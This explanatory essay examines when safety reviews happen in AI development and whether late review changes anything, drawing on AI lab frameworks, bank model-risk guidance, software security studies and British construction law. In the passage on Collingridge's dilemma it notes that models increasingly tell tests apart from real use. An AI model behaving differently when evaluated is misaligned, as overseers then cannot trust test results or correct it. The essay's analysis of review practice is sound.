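# When safety review happens in AI development, and whether late review changes anything

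## What safety review is, when it can happen and what it can change

Safety review is an examination of a system's possible harms by people whose task is to find them, and it ends in a finding or a decision. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) review their models this way, most visibly just before a public release. The main question about these reviews is whether they come too late to change the system, and a related one is what gives reviewers the power to change anything. Builders, aircraft makers, space agencies and software firms faced both questions long before AI companies did, and official inquiries into their failures record in some detail who reviewed what, when, and with what result.

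Some organisations use a review gate, a point in development that work may not pass until the review is complete. Without a gate, a review can run alongside the work and finish after the decision it should have informed.

### The stages of an AI system's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that can do many kinds of task. Developers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet. They remove duplicates and harmful content, and can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The first and longest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of this material. Pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

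In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises those they don't. They alternate this with testing until the model meets their specification, then connect it to other software, such as web access, tools and filters that block harmful requests. The developer's staff may use the resulting system before it is released to the public, or it may only ever be used internally. Both are called internal deployment. Release makes the system available to people outside the developer. A deployer, which is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, then adopts it. For example, a retailer might build a customer service chatbot on another company's model.

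| Stage | Decisions still open | Already costly to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Data selection | Nearly everything: what the model will learn from, how training will work, what access the model will get | Little beyond the labour of gathering data |
| Pretraining | Whether to continue, change the remaining data, or go back to a snapshot (a saved version of the model) | The computing time spent, and what the model has already learned |
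| Post-training | Which behaviour to reward; which tools to attach; whether to release at all | Most of the knowledge that came from pretraining |
| Internal deployment | Which staff and systems may use the model, with what permissions and monitoring | The trained model, and any internal work that relies on it |
| Release | Filters, access limits and withdrawal, if the developer hosts the model itself | The trained model, and customers' products that depend on it |
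| Adoption by a deployer | Whether to use the system, for which tasks, with what human checks | Everything the developer decided |

Pretraining brings the largest jump in cost. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer who decides after pretraining that the model should not have learned a subject can train it again or try "unlearning" algorithms, which suppress a capability in the finished model. Current algorithms can be fragile and can have unintended effects on the model's other abilities.

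Since early 2025, gains in ability have increasingly come from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. A review at the end of pretraining would therefore examine a weaker model than the one the company ships. After release, a company that runs a model on its own servers can still tighten a filter or withdraw the product. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily.

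The stages also don't follow a strict order. Developers update released systems by fine-tuning them further, without repeating pretraining, so a review before the release of a new version may come well after the release of the underlying model. A flaw in that model can pass from version to version.

### Architecture in the broad sense

Machine-learning engineers usually use "architecture" to mean the layout of a neural network. For judging a review, it is more useful to define architecture broadly, as the decisions about a system that are hard to reverse. For an AI model, these include its training data, its training method and the access its developer gives it. Access is included because other things soon depend on it. Once a company has built its daily work around a model that can run code and send email, removing those permissions disrupts that work. A content filter, even a sophisticated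 one, is instead a safeguard, a protection placed around a finished system, because the developer can replace it without retraining the model.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly argues from the history of the internet that as AI systems become interconnected and part of infrastructure, early design choices will shape how well anyone can govern them later. Software engineers have a stronger and more measurable version of this claim, called the delayed issue effect, in which a fault takes much more effort to fix the longer it stays in a system.

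### What a review can change

A review may change the design, add a safeguard, restrict use, delay release, produce only paperwork, or change nothing.

Suppose a company is building an AI assistant to answer customers' questions in pharmacies, and its reviewers discover that the assistant sometimes gives the adult dose when a parent asks about a child. If the company retrains the model on guidance about children's medicines, the review has changed the design. If engineers instead add a filter that passes questions about children to the pharmacist, the review has added a safeguard, but the model can still give the wrong answer to any question the filter misses. The company might restrict use by selling the assistant only to pharmacists. It might delay the launch by a month, which helps only if someone uses the time to work on the problem. It might record the risk in a register, have a director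 sign the entry, and launch the product unchanged on the planned date. Or the reviewers might report the finding by email and get no reply.

The order runs roughly from deep changes to shallow ones, not from best to worst. A filter may be the sensible answer to a small fault, and even paperwork has some value to whoever investigates later. Changing nothing counts against reviewers only if there was something to find. The scale can also overstate or understate the effect of review. Companies postpone launches for commercial reasons and may credit the safety team. Developers who expect a strict review may fix faults before it begins, which makes a good review system appear to change little.

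Timing plausibly limits how large a change a review can bring about. Six months before launch, the pharmacy company could retrain its model without much disruption. In the last week, retraining would mean missing the launch, so managers would steer the reviewers towards the filter.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that reviewers usually cannot know at the start what to look for. If so, reviewing everything then would not solve the problem. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the two conditions behind the argument: to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. Early on, people lack that knowledge, and by the time the harms are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control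 has become costly and slow".

Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see the damage but found the car very hard to change. Part of the difficulty is what Collingridge called entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds that people gather around a technology and have an interest in keeping it. Such dependence and interests can also develop on a smaller scale inside a single company, when product teams build on a model and managers commit to a launch date.

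The dilemma is worse for AI models than for most engineered products. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge before it is built, but a model's abilities are partly unknown until the developer has trained it, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and researchers still understand the inner workings poorly. At the data stage, when almost everything can still be changed, reviewers have no model to examine and must reason from earlier or smaller ones. By the time they can test the model itself, the developer has already paid for pretraining. Even then, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

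*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the signs by which Collingridge recognised an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He applied them to nuclear power, high-rise building systems and the US space shuttle, among others. A large pretraining run fits the last three signs well, but its lead time is shorter than a reactor's. This helps AI developers, because each new model gives them another chance to act on what they learned from the last.

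Collingridge still thought some control was possible, and advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. For an AI developer, this might mean saving snapshots during training, widening access in steps, or keeping a model's weights private until people have more experience with it. Croy objected that making decisions easy to correct costs money, and that people who cannot foresee a harm cannot tell how much to spend on being able to correct it. Croy argued instead that knowledge comes by degrees. Nobody could foresee every effect of the electric car in 1990, but forecasters could do far better than their predecessors had with the motor car in 1908.

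The developers of most new AI models have already tested the previous generation. They know many of its faults and can plan the next model's training with those faults in mind, so an early review has some evidence to draw on. The review will be weakest on abilities that no earlier model had, which are often the ones that worry reviewers most.

### Where reviewers' power comes from

A reviewer can spot a harm in time and still achieve nothing if nobody has to act on the warning. Bank regulators have addressed this problem for the statistical models that banks use to grant loans, value investments and decide how much capital to hold. A wrong model can lose a bank a great deal of money. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, widely known as SR 11-7. Its guiding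 principle is "effective challenge", which it defines as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes". If a model needed changing and the criticism changed nothing, it doesn't meet this definition, however expert it was.

The Federal Reserve and OCC said that challenging a model effectively takes incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers and when pay and culture support criticism. Competence is the technical skill to do the analysis. Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and the backing of senior managers. The regulators suggested looking for evidence of influence in a pattern of cases where a bank had changed a model, or its use of one, after a review. They wanted banks to reject a model whose faults were too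 severe to fix, and to give control staff the authority to restrict a model's use. They also warned against relying on a model's users for criticism, since users are less likely to question a result that favours them.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text keeps effective challenge and extends it over a model's whole life, from development to monitoring. But it drops the sentence about control staff's authority to restrict models, and it now allows a model to be used before validation is complete if there is an urgent business need. The guidance sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. Effective challenge therefore applies to AI developers only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect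 because a bank can compare a model's forecasts with what later happened, while a general-purpose AI model has no single output to check.

AI reviewers' influence depends on their timing, reporting line and stop authority. Timing determines how much of the system can still be changed when they arrive. The reporting line is the chain of managers who set a reviewer's budget, pay and priorities. Stop authority is the power to halt work or release without the agreement of the people whose work is halted. A company can grant any of these without the others. A safety researcher who joins a project on its first day but answers to the head of the product can propose any change but can't insist on it. An independent office that sees only the finished model can speak freely, but nobody will reopen the choices it discusses. Someone with a veto in the week before launch has power, but using it has such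 serious consequences that even a determined person will hesitate.

AI companies' published safety frameworks combine these powers in different ways. In the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, Meta has one risk level at which it will not release a model and a higher one at which it stops development. OpenAI also halts development only at its highest level, while Amazon's threshold applies to public deployment. At the chipmaker Nvidia, a business unit leader must approve a model at the second-highest risk level, and only models at the highest level go to an independent committee. These frameworks commonly start with a test of the model's capabilities and end, once safeguards are in place, with an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because capability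 tests can only be run on an existing model, even a power to stop development will come into play after most of the expensive choices, unless the company tests snapshots during training.

How much the reporting line itself matters is debatable. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC treated separate reporting lines as a support for independence, but told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies went further and said the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on organisational structure. They are probably right that structure doesn't guarantee a good review. But a rigorous review takes time and money and can delay a launch, and the managers in the reporting line decide whether the reviewer gets that time and money.

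## Software security: the cost of late fixes and the effect of early design choices

Security staff in software companies have pressed for early review for decades. They call this "shift left", which means moving security or safety work to earlier stages of development, on the left-hand side of a project timeline. Their favourite argument is that a fault costs up to 100 times more to fix after release than during design, but the evidence for that figure is old and hard to trace. There is better evidence that early decisions can keep a whole class of faults out of a product.

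### The origin of the hundredfold figure

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, first described the rising cost of late fixes in 1976, when programmers still used punched cards, and published the best-known version of the claim in *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). A chart in the book shows the relative cost of fixing a fault rising about a hundredfold on large projects before the software reaches the customer, and rising less steeply on small ones. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced the data to large 1970s systems at IBM, the aerospace company TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. The data points are not available for any of them, and for TRW and GTE it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

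The reasoning behind the curve is plausible. Changing one sentence in a list of requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of user instructions. But the claim seems to have spread widely because it was plausible, without new data to support it. When Menzies and colleagues traced later citations, nearly all of them led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. They could identify only nine sources with evidence from real projects, and Boehm had already used four of those in 1981. A 2004 NASA paper had some project data of its own and also listed nine entries as studies of what errors cost, but of those nine, only Boehm's book contained real data. Four of the other entries were fictitious examples, and one gave a ratio of 1,000 to 1 without evidence.

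Software engineers believe that requirements errors are cheapest to fix early and most expensive to fix in production, despite having little evidence for it. Menzies and colleagues asked 16 practitioners whether they agreed, and the median answer was 5 out of 5, the strongest agreement with any of the 11 rules in the survey. Thirty researchers gave the same rule a median of 4. These samples are small, but nothing in them suggests that the profession had noticed the lack of evidence.

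Another often-cited source is a study by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", which supposedly found that fixing a bug in design is 100 times cheaper than fixing it after implementation. The Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a group of outside advisers to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), looked for the study. *Secure By Design* (2024), the committee's report, found no evidence that the institute was an official research body. The institute appears to have been an internal IBM programme that has not existed since the 1980s. The committee also could not tell which costs lay behind Boehm's 1988 statement that fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times more expensive.

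The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee noted general agreement that finding flaws early pays, but said nobody could tell companies how much to invest. It asked for new studies and said that if they show no measurable financial effect, it may make sense to stop using money as the argument for secure development. Its own examples suggest why this might be necessary. The retailer Target and the software company SolarWinds both kept their place in the market after well-known security breaches.

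The old number is still in use. According to CyberScoop, a report by Secure Code Warrior, which sells developer training, credits the National Institute of Standards and Technology with the claim that flaws at the deployment stage can cost 30 to 100 times more.

### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues tested the delayed issue effect on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small or medium-sized, and they included banking systems, shopping sites, medical devices and engineering tools. All the teams used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where two of the four authors worked. Developers who follow it log their working time to the minute. They check their own work after each stage, then inspect one another's, and record the stages at which each fault entered the product and was removed. The institute's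 database held about 47,000 of these fault records from 212 projects, and the researchers excluded 41 projects with too few faults to analyse.

Fix time here is the total time developers spent on a review or test, divided by the number of faults found. If three people spend half an hour each on a design inspection and remove nine faults, each fault counts as ten minutes. That includes finding the fault, repairing it and checking the repair. The method overstates the fix time for faults from long test runs that find few of them, so if anything it tends to make late fixes look slower than they are.

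| Stage where the fault entered | Median at the earliest check | Median at the latest check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes (design inspection) | 11 minutes (system test) | 1.1 |
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) | 3.0 |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) | 1.8 |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) | 1.3 |
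| Coding | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) | 1.6 |

The researchers then tested which of these differences were more than noise. For faults from each stage, they used the Scott-Knott procedure, which finds the division between checks that best separates short fix times from long ones. They accepted a division only if a bootstrap test, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data, showed a difference at 99% confidence and the A12 statistic was at least 0.6. A12 is the probability that a fix picked at random from one group takes longer than a fix picked at random from the other, so 0.5 means no difference.

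Only the increase for planning faults met both conditions, and it was threefold. No increase in the table was close to a hundredfold. Requirements faults took a median of 13 minutes to fix at requirements review and 24 at system test, and coding faults took 10 minutes at code review and 13 at system test, but neither increase was statistically significant. Some medians fell with delay. The median for requirements faults was only 9 minutes at design inspection, probably by chance.

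### How far the result reaches

None of these faults came from released software, where the security argument matters most. Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's curve also rises steeply before delivery, so their data should still have shown a large effect. That is a fair reply about the curve, but fixing a released product has consequences that developers' time logs would not record. Customers have to install the fix, perhaps after testing it and taking a system offline, and attackers may exploit the flaw before they do.

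The projects were also small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. A "late" fault might therefore be only seven weeks old, and the person who introduced it probably still remembers the code. Boehm drew a flatter cost line for small projects, so the result refutes the hundredfold figure as a general law but is fairly consistent with his view of projects this size.

All 171 teams used the same method, and their developers removed 44% of the faults before any coding began. The method also required extensive record-keeping, and teams that volunteer for that are unlikely to be typical. The paper makes no claim about teams that work differently. A search for the effect within subsets of the data was inconclusive, because the largest subset had 17 projects and the fix times varied too much.

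The same variation weakens the main result a little. For requirements faults at system test, the middle half of fix times spanned 108 minutes, more than four times the median. The slowest tenth of those fixes took at least 126 minutes, compared with 42 at requirements review. A test based on medians and A12 is also poor at detecting an increase in fix time that affects only a few faults. If 19 late faults in 20 took as long to fix as early ones and the twentieth took 100 times as long, the average fix would take about six times as long, but the median would hardly move. A random late fix would take longer than a random early one only about 53% of the time, well below the study's 60% threshold. A security flaw in a product's basic design could easily be such a fault. The study did not separate faults by severity, and about a quarter of the fixes were corrections to documentation.

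Menzies and colleagues also cite evidence against their finding. At a series of workshops, participants from Toshiba reported that a fault on a large project cost 137 times more to fix after delivery than early on, and participants from IBM reported 117 times more. Neither company supplied data that anyone could check. By contrast, NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain non-critical faults took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

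The most useful of these cases is a million-line missile defence system that Royce studied. Changes to the design, including the architecture, took about twice as much effort as changes in coding and testing, and the cost of a fix rose only slowly through those later stages. Boehm attributed this slow rise to a development process that had dealt with the riskiest architectural decisions at the start. Menzies and colleagues allow for something similar in military projects, where the basic design of an aircraft carrier may be too expensive to change once building starts, but a team can keep revising the software for its radar displays.

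The studies give little reason to hurry every kind of review. An ordinary coding fault can wait a few weeks at little cost, but the case for reviewing a project's architecture early is stronger.

### Threat modelling and final review at Microsoft

Microsoft tried to review security both early and late in development. In 2004, the company made its Security Development Lifecycle mandatory for most products, two years after Bill Gates told staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. The lifecycle adds security work to each stage of development, and its best-known parts are threat modelling at the design stage and a final security review before release.

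In threat modelling, engineers draw how data will move through the planned product, mark the points where it passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, and ask what an attacker could do at each. For example, a photo-sharing service might plan to convert customers' pictures on the same machine that stores their passwords. The drawing would show that a malicious picture could put the passwords at risk, and the team could move the converter to a separate machine before writing any code.

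The final review is a gate at which a security adviser checks that the product team has done the earlier work and dealt with the faults it turned up. The adviser can hold up a release but doesn't have full authority to stop it. If the adviser and the team can't agree, executives decide, and they can release the product over the adviser's objection.

It is hard to say how much the lifecycle achieved. Microsoft compared successive versions of its own products and reported fewer publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in those that had gone through it. But a new version of Windows differs from the old one in much more than its security process, and the number of disclosed flaws depends on how hard outsiders look. Microsoft also introduced threat modelling, new coding rules, automated tools and the final review together, so a lower count cannot show whether the design work or the final review made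 the difference.

CISA's praise for Microsoft's more recent security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, has the same weakness. The agency calls the initiative "a beacon of proactive security", but cites a progress report on the company's priorities, not a fall in vulnerabilities.

### Android's choice of programming languages

Google has published much better data on the effect of a single early decision. Much of Android, its operating system for phones, is written in C and C++, which require programmers to manage memory themselves. A small mistake can let a program read or write outside the memory it has reserved, and attackers can often use such mistakes to take control of the device. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of these errors. Around 2019, the Android team began to favour them for new code but left most of the old code as it was.

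Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). Their share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). A share can fall just because other flaws become more common, but the number of memory-safety flaws fell too. There were 223 in 2019, according to the Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*, and Google projected 36 for 2024 based on the 27 it had recorded by September.

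The number fell this far even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that people find and fix a fairly steady fraction of the remaining flaws each year, so the number left in a piece of code shrinks exponentially with its age. If the average flaw survives for λ years, code that is *t* years old has e^(−*t*/λ) times the flaw density of new code. Google's observations of Android and its Chromium browser suggest a λ of about two and a half years, which would give new code about 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. With the longer lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software, the factor is 3.4.

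Most memory-safety flaws are in recently written code, so a team that writes its new code in a memory-safe language removes the main source of these flaws. Google's engineers simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and gradually moves new work into memory-safe languages over ten years. Memory-safety flaws fell steeply in the simulation even though the total amount of unsafe code kept growing.

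Several other things could have contributed to the real fall. Google was also hardening its old C and C++ code during these years, and says this may be why the results beat the simulation. The number of reports also varies from year to year, and was unusually high in 2023. Outside researchers losing interest in Android is unlikely to be the main cause, because they seem to have kept finding other kinds of flaws. The 223 flaws in 2019 were 76% of the total and the 36 in 2024 were 24%, which implies that all other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 to about 115. There is no version of Android that stayed with C++ for comparison, and Google is counting its own flaws, but the timing, the mechanism and the rise in other flaws all fit the company's explanation.

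Vander Stoep reports one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, against about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. An estimate from a single flaw is very uncertain, and people have had much less time to search the Rust code. But even if the Rust figure is ten times too low, the rate in C and C++ is still about 500 times higher. Rust also seems to have saved work. Changes in Rust spent about 25% less time in code review than similar-sized changes in C++, and the team reversed medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Developers may have picked Rust for tasks that suited it, which would exaggerate its advantage.

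That one flaw is a good reason to keep late protections too. It was in CrabbyAVIF, a component for reading image files, and the team fixed it before any public release. Even without the fix, Android's memory allocator would have made the flaw impossible to exploit, because it places guard pages around large blocks of memory. Late protections are also useful because about 4% of the Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", which programmers use for operations the language normally forbids.

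Newer figures don't show whether the decline has continued. Google fixed 25 Android vulnerabilities in October 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*) and 216 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). These totals cover flaws of every kind, and the nearly ninefold jump in a month probably reflects when Google found flaws and bundled fixes more than how engineers wrote the code.

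Android's experience is more direct evidence for early decisions than for early review. The team moved away from C++ for new code because handling memory-safety flaws had become steadily more costly and complicated, not because a reviewer blocked its use. Years of late findings therefore informed a choice made before the new code was written. AI developers can likewise use one model's faults to plan the next, but they don't yet have an equivalent of a language that rules out a class of errors.

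### Automated checks in the build process

Most companies that say they have shifted left have adopted DevSecOps, a more modest step than Google's. In practice, this mainly means adding automated security checks to the system that builds and tests software whenever a developer submits a change. Some tools scan the source code for known kinds of mistakes, and others probe the program while it runs. These checks run early in the life of each change, but often long after the team has settled the product's design.

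The evidence for the benefits is thin. *Security-First Approach to API Pipeline Development with Zero-Trust Architecture* (2026) cites a technology firm whose security incidents fell by 30% and a financial company that found 40% fewer vulnerabilities after release. Both figures come from case studies by Practical DevSecOps, a training business, and the paper warns that they may not reflect the industry average. The Secure Code Warrior report that CyberScoop covered gives reductions of 20% to 80% across its case studies, with the larger ones in smaller organisations. A range that wide is of little use to a manager, and firms where the checks failed are less likely to become case studies.

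Studies of software teams have found gaps in their security testing. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a literature review, describes an older analysis of more than 34,000 open-source projects, which found that only a minority included security scanning in their automated builds. It also describes a more recent survey of 156 software professionals, most of whom knew about DevSecOps, though few worked in teams that adjusted their security tests in response to earlier results. *A Systematic Literature Review on Continuous Integration and Deployment* (2025) lists similar problems reported in earlier studies, including weak automated testing, poor security awareness and the limits of scanning tools.

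Those limits are partly inherent in the tools. A scanner can recognise a mistake in a line of code, but it will rarely notice that the passwords are on the wrong machine. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee says many current checks cannot find even most instances of the kind of flaw they look for. Resilient Cyber, an industry newsletter, blames the market for favouring tools, which are easy to sell and which investors understand, over threat modelling, which takes skilled people's time. It says developers therefore receive long lists of warnings, many of them false, and come to resent the security team. Even an early warning changes nothing if developers have learned to ignore it, and whether anyone makes them act on it depends partly on who the security team reports to.

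So the independent studies show that automated checks are patchy and often shallow. The checks probably still have value because they catch common mistakes within minutes, but buying scanners is not the same as reviewing a system's architecture.

### When AI finds the faults

AI has made software flaws much cheaper to find. Nicole Perlroth, a former cybersecurity reporter for *The New York Times*, wrote in November 2026 that AI had tripled the pace at which vulnerabilities were discovered compared with the previous year. *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington* (McAfee, 2026) also quotes Perlroth as saying that the average time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days. That would mean attackers typically start using a flaw about a week before a fix is available. Whatever the exact numbers, people who run software are under pressure to install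 more fixes and to install them faster.

Microsoft's email and office services failed on 11 November, a communications fault grounded flights across the United States on the 13th, banks had trouble on the 16th, and the National Security Agency (NSA) lost its classified internal network on the 17th. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that many of the problems seemed to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them.

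Hurried patching may explain some of these failures, but the evidence is second-hand. The *Washington Sun*, citing three anonymous sources, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to close gaps that AI models had found. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) repeats this account. Grantham-Philips and colleagues say only that, in general, organisations race to patch flaws found by AI tools before hackers can attack, and that the rush can cause glitches. *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from former security officials that pressure to fix flaws quickly raises the risk of downtime if people are not careful.

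AI has shifted the cost of late fixes from developers towards the customers who install them. Boehm and Menzies both measured, in different ways, what it takes a developer to repair a fault. AI can cut that to very little at any stage. It helps a bank much less, because the bank has to install each patch on thousands of machines without interrupting payments. A flaw that the developer removes before release never reaches the bank. Easier repairs might therefore make early review more valuable to customers while making it less urgent for the developer, who bears only part of the cost of a bad patch.

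Developers can run the same AI tools on new code before they ship it, which should help, but old code is the harder problem. Google's decay curve reflects how quickly people found and fixed flaws with the tools of the time. If AI turns up flaws that human researchers had missed for a decade, some code that looked safe because of its age will need many patches at once, and the organisations that depend on it will have to decide how much to test each patch before installing it.

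## British construction: safety duties at the design stage and approval before building

The construction industry has a curve much like Boehm's, and British law has applied the idea behind it in two ways. Since 1995, designers have had a legal duty to consider the safety of the people who will build their designs, but the law gives nobody on the project a veto. Since 2023, developers of tall residential buildings in England have also needed a regulator's approval before they start work, and long queues for approval have built up.

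### Szymberski's curve

If an architect makes the wall around a flat roof 42 inches high, it also serves as a guardrail for roofers. If the wall is lower, the contractor must put up a temporary rail or rely on harnesses, and workers need such protection again whenever the roof is repaired. In 1997, Szymberski used this kind of reasoning to chart the ability to influence safety over the life of a project. That ability starts high at the concept stage, falls steeply through detailed design and purchasing, and is already low when construction begins.

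The chart's vertical axis runs from "low" to "high" without units, and Szymberski did not derive the line from measurements. Karakhan, Rajendran and Gambatese (2018) say in *Validation of Time-Safety Influence Curve Using Empirical Safety and Injury Data* that the line rested mainly on anecdotes and personal judgement. Advocates of safer design cite it almost universally anyway, according to Lingard, Saunders and colleagues in *The relationship between pre-construction decision-making and the effectiveness of risk control*.

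### Judging 224 deaths after the fact

The best-known evidence that design matters comes from Behm (2004), in *Establishing the Link between Construction Fatalities and Disabling Injuries*, a dissertation that Behm turned into a journal article in 2005. Behm took a random sample of reports from a US government programme that investigates selected deaths at work, and asked three questions about each of 224 construction deaths:

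1. Did the permanent structure fail because of its design, or prevent the contractor from using a temporary safety measure?
2. Would any suggestion on an existing list of more than 400 safer design practices have reduced the risk?
3. Could Behm think of a new design suggestion that would have reduced it?

Behm linked a death to design if at least one answer was "yes". This linked 88 deaths, and he marked another six as "maybe", for a total of 94, or 42% of the deaths reviewed. In one case, a worker covering ductwork with a fire blanket fell through a skylight opening. Behm judged that a domed skylight with shatterproof glass, or a guardrail around it, would have reduced the risk.

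The 42% consists mostly of deaths where a design suggestion would have lowered the risk, so it is not the share of deaths that designers caused. Those deaths were linked to design through the second question, which got a "yes" for 34.8% of the deaths. Only 4.5% got a "yes" to the first question, which is the closest to a question about cause. For 47 deaths, the suggestion was to design in attachment points for lifelines, guardrails or scaffolding, which a worker would still have had to use. For 12, it was to print the local utility companies' contact details on the drawings. That might have led someone to get a power line switched off, but the contact details alone would not have prevented a death.

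Behm also worked from files that other people had compiled for other purposes, usually without the architect's drawings or an interview with the designer. In a second sample of 226 accidents from state safety inspectors' records, Behm linked about 25% to design. The figure was 40.5% for deaths and 22.2% for disabling injuries, and Behm attributed the gap to the inspectors' fuller notes on deaths. If so, more detailed records could raise the percentage.

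Hindsight probably inflates the figure too. Behm argued that a safety professional has less reason for bias than an architect or a contractor, which is fair when the bias comes from avoiding blame. But a person who knows how someone died and has a list of 400 improvements will often find one that fits. Lingard and colleagues cite accident researchers' name for this problem, "what-you-look-for-is-what-you-find". The method also has no comparison group. Many buildings with the same low roof walls went up without a death, and Behm's sample cannot show how much the low walls increased the danger.

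Other studies got similar results. Lingard and colleagues report that a 2003 study for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, identified design as a factor in about half of 100 non-fatal accidents. In 2008, Driscoll and colleagues classed 44% of construction deaths in Australia as design-related. The agreement is only mildly reassuring because both studies also looked backwards from accidents. An older European figure, that 60% of fatal construction accidents arise from decisions made before work reaches the site, is weaker still because Behm could not tell how it was derived.

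### Following projects forward

Lingard and colleagues avoided the hindsight problem by studying projects while they were under way. They chose 43 pieces of work, such as a roof or a set of foundations, on 23 projects in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, and asked the people involved when they had decided on each safety measure. They then scored each measure, giving five points for removing a hazard, four for replacing it with something less dangerous, three for physically separating workers from it, two for safe working procedures, and one for protective equipment such as helmets.

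Teams that had chosen a larger share of their measures before construction tended to have higher average scores. The correlation was 0.74, which is strong for this kind of research. This result supports the general idea behind Szymberski's curve but cannot confirm its shape, because the researchers recorded only whether a decision came before or during construction.

Part of the correlation may come from differences between the countries and the jobs. The Australian and New Zealand work scored 3.69 on average and the American work 2.48, and the published correlation pools the two. Australian law requires designers to consider builders' safety, while American law mostly leaves site safety to the contractor. Behm cites a 1992 survey in which many US designers said lawyers had told them not to get involved in it. Some jobs also leave little room for good design. The lowest score, 1.73, was for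 managing traffic while a crew resurfaced one lane of a four-lane bridge, where even early planning can't remove the cars completely.

A high score also doesn't show that there were fewer injuries. Karakhan and colleagues provide more direct evidence from 64 US projects, where earlier attention to safety was associated with lower incident rates. They describe this as validating the curve. It is good evidence of an association, but firms that think about safety early are probably more careful in other ways too.

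So the case for acting at the design stage is reasonably good, and better than the case for hurrying to fix ordinary software bugs, though it gives little guidance on who should act.

### Three versions of the British regulations

A 1992 European directive required governments to make safety part of the design and planning of construction projects. Britain responded with the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 1994, known as CDM, which took effect on 31 March 1995. Regulation 13, which Behm reproduces, required designers to avoid foreseeable risks to the people who would build or clean the structure, to deal with risks at source, and to prefer measures that protect everyone over measures that protect one worker at a time. The duty applied only as far as "reasonably practicable". Designers also had to cooperate with a planning supervisor, whom the client appointed to coordinate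 safety during design.

Behm cites British research from 2000 which found that many designers were not complying with their safety duties, knew little about health and safety, and in many cases were not interested. The 2007 version of the regulations replaced the planning supervisor with a CDM coordinator, who advised the client, checked that designers were cooperating on safety, and passed information to the contractor. But the coordinator could not order a designer to change anything. The regulations also required clients to appoint a coordinator as soon as practicable after initial design work had begun, so one appointed on time could still start after the building's basic form had been drawn.

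The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that clients often appointed safety coordinators late and that the coordinators had little influence on the design. They were typically outside consultants, so they had some independence from the architect but took no part in the daily decisions about materials, structure and layout. A coordinator who received finished drawings could comment on them, add to the risk register and request additions such as a handrail.

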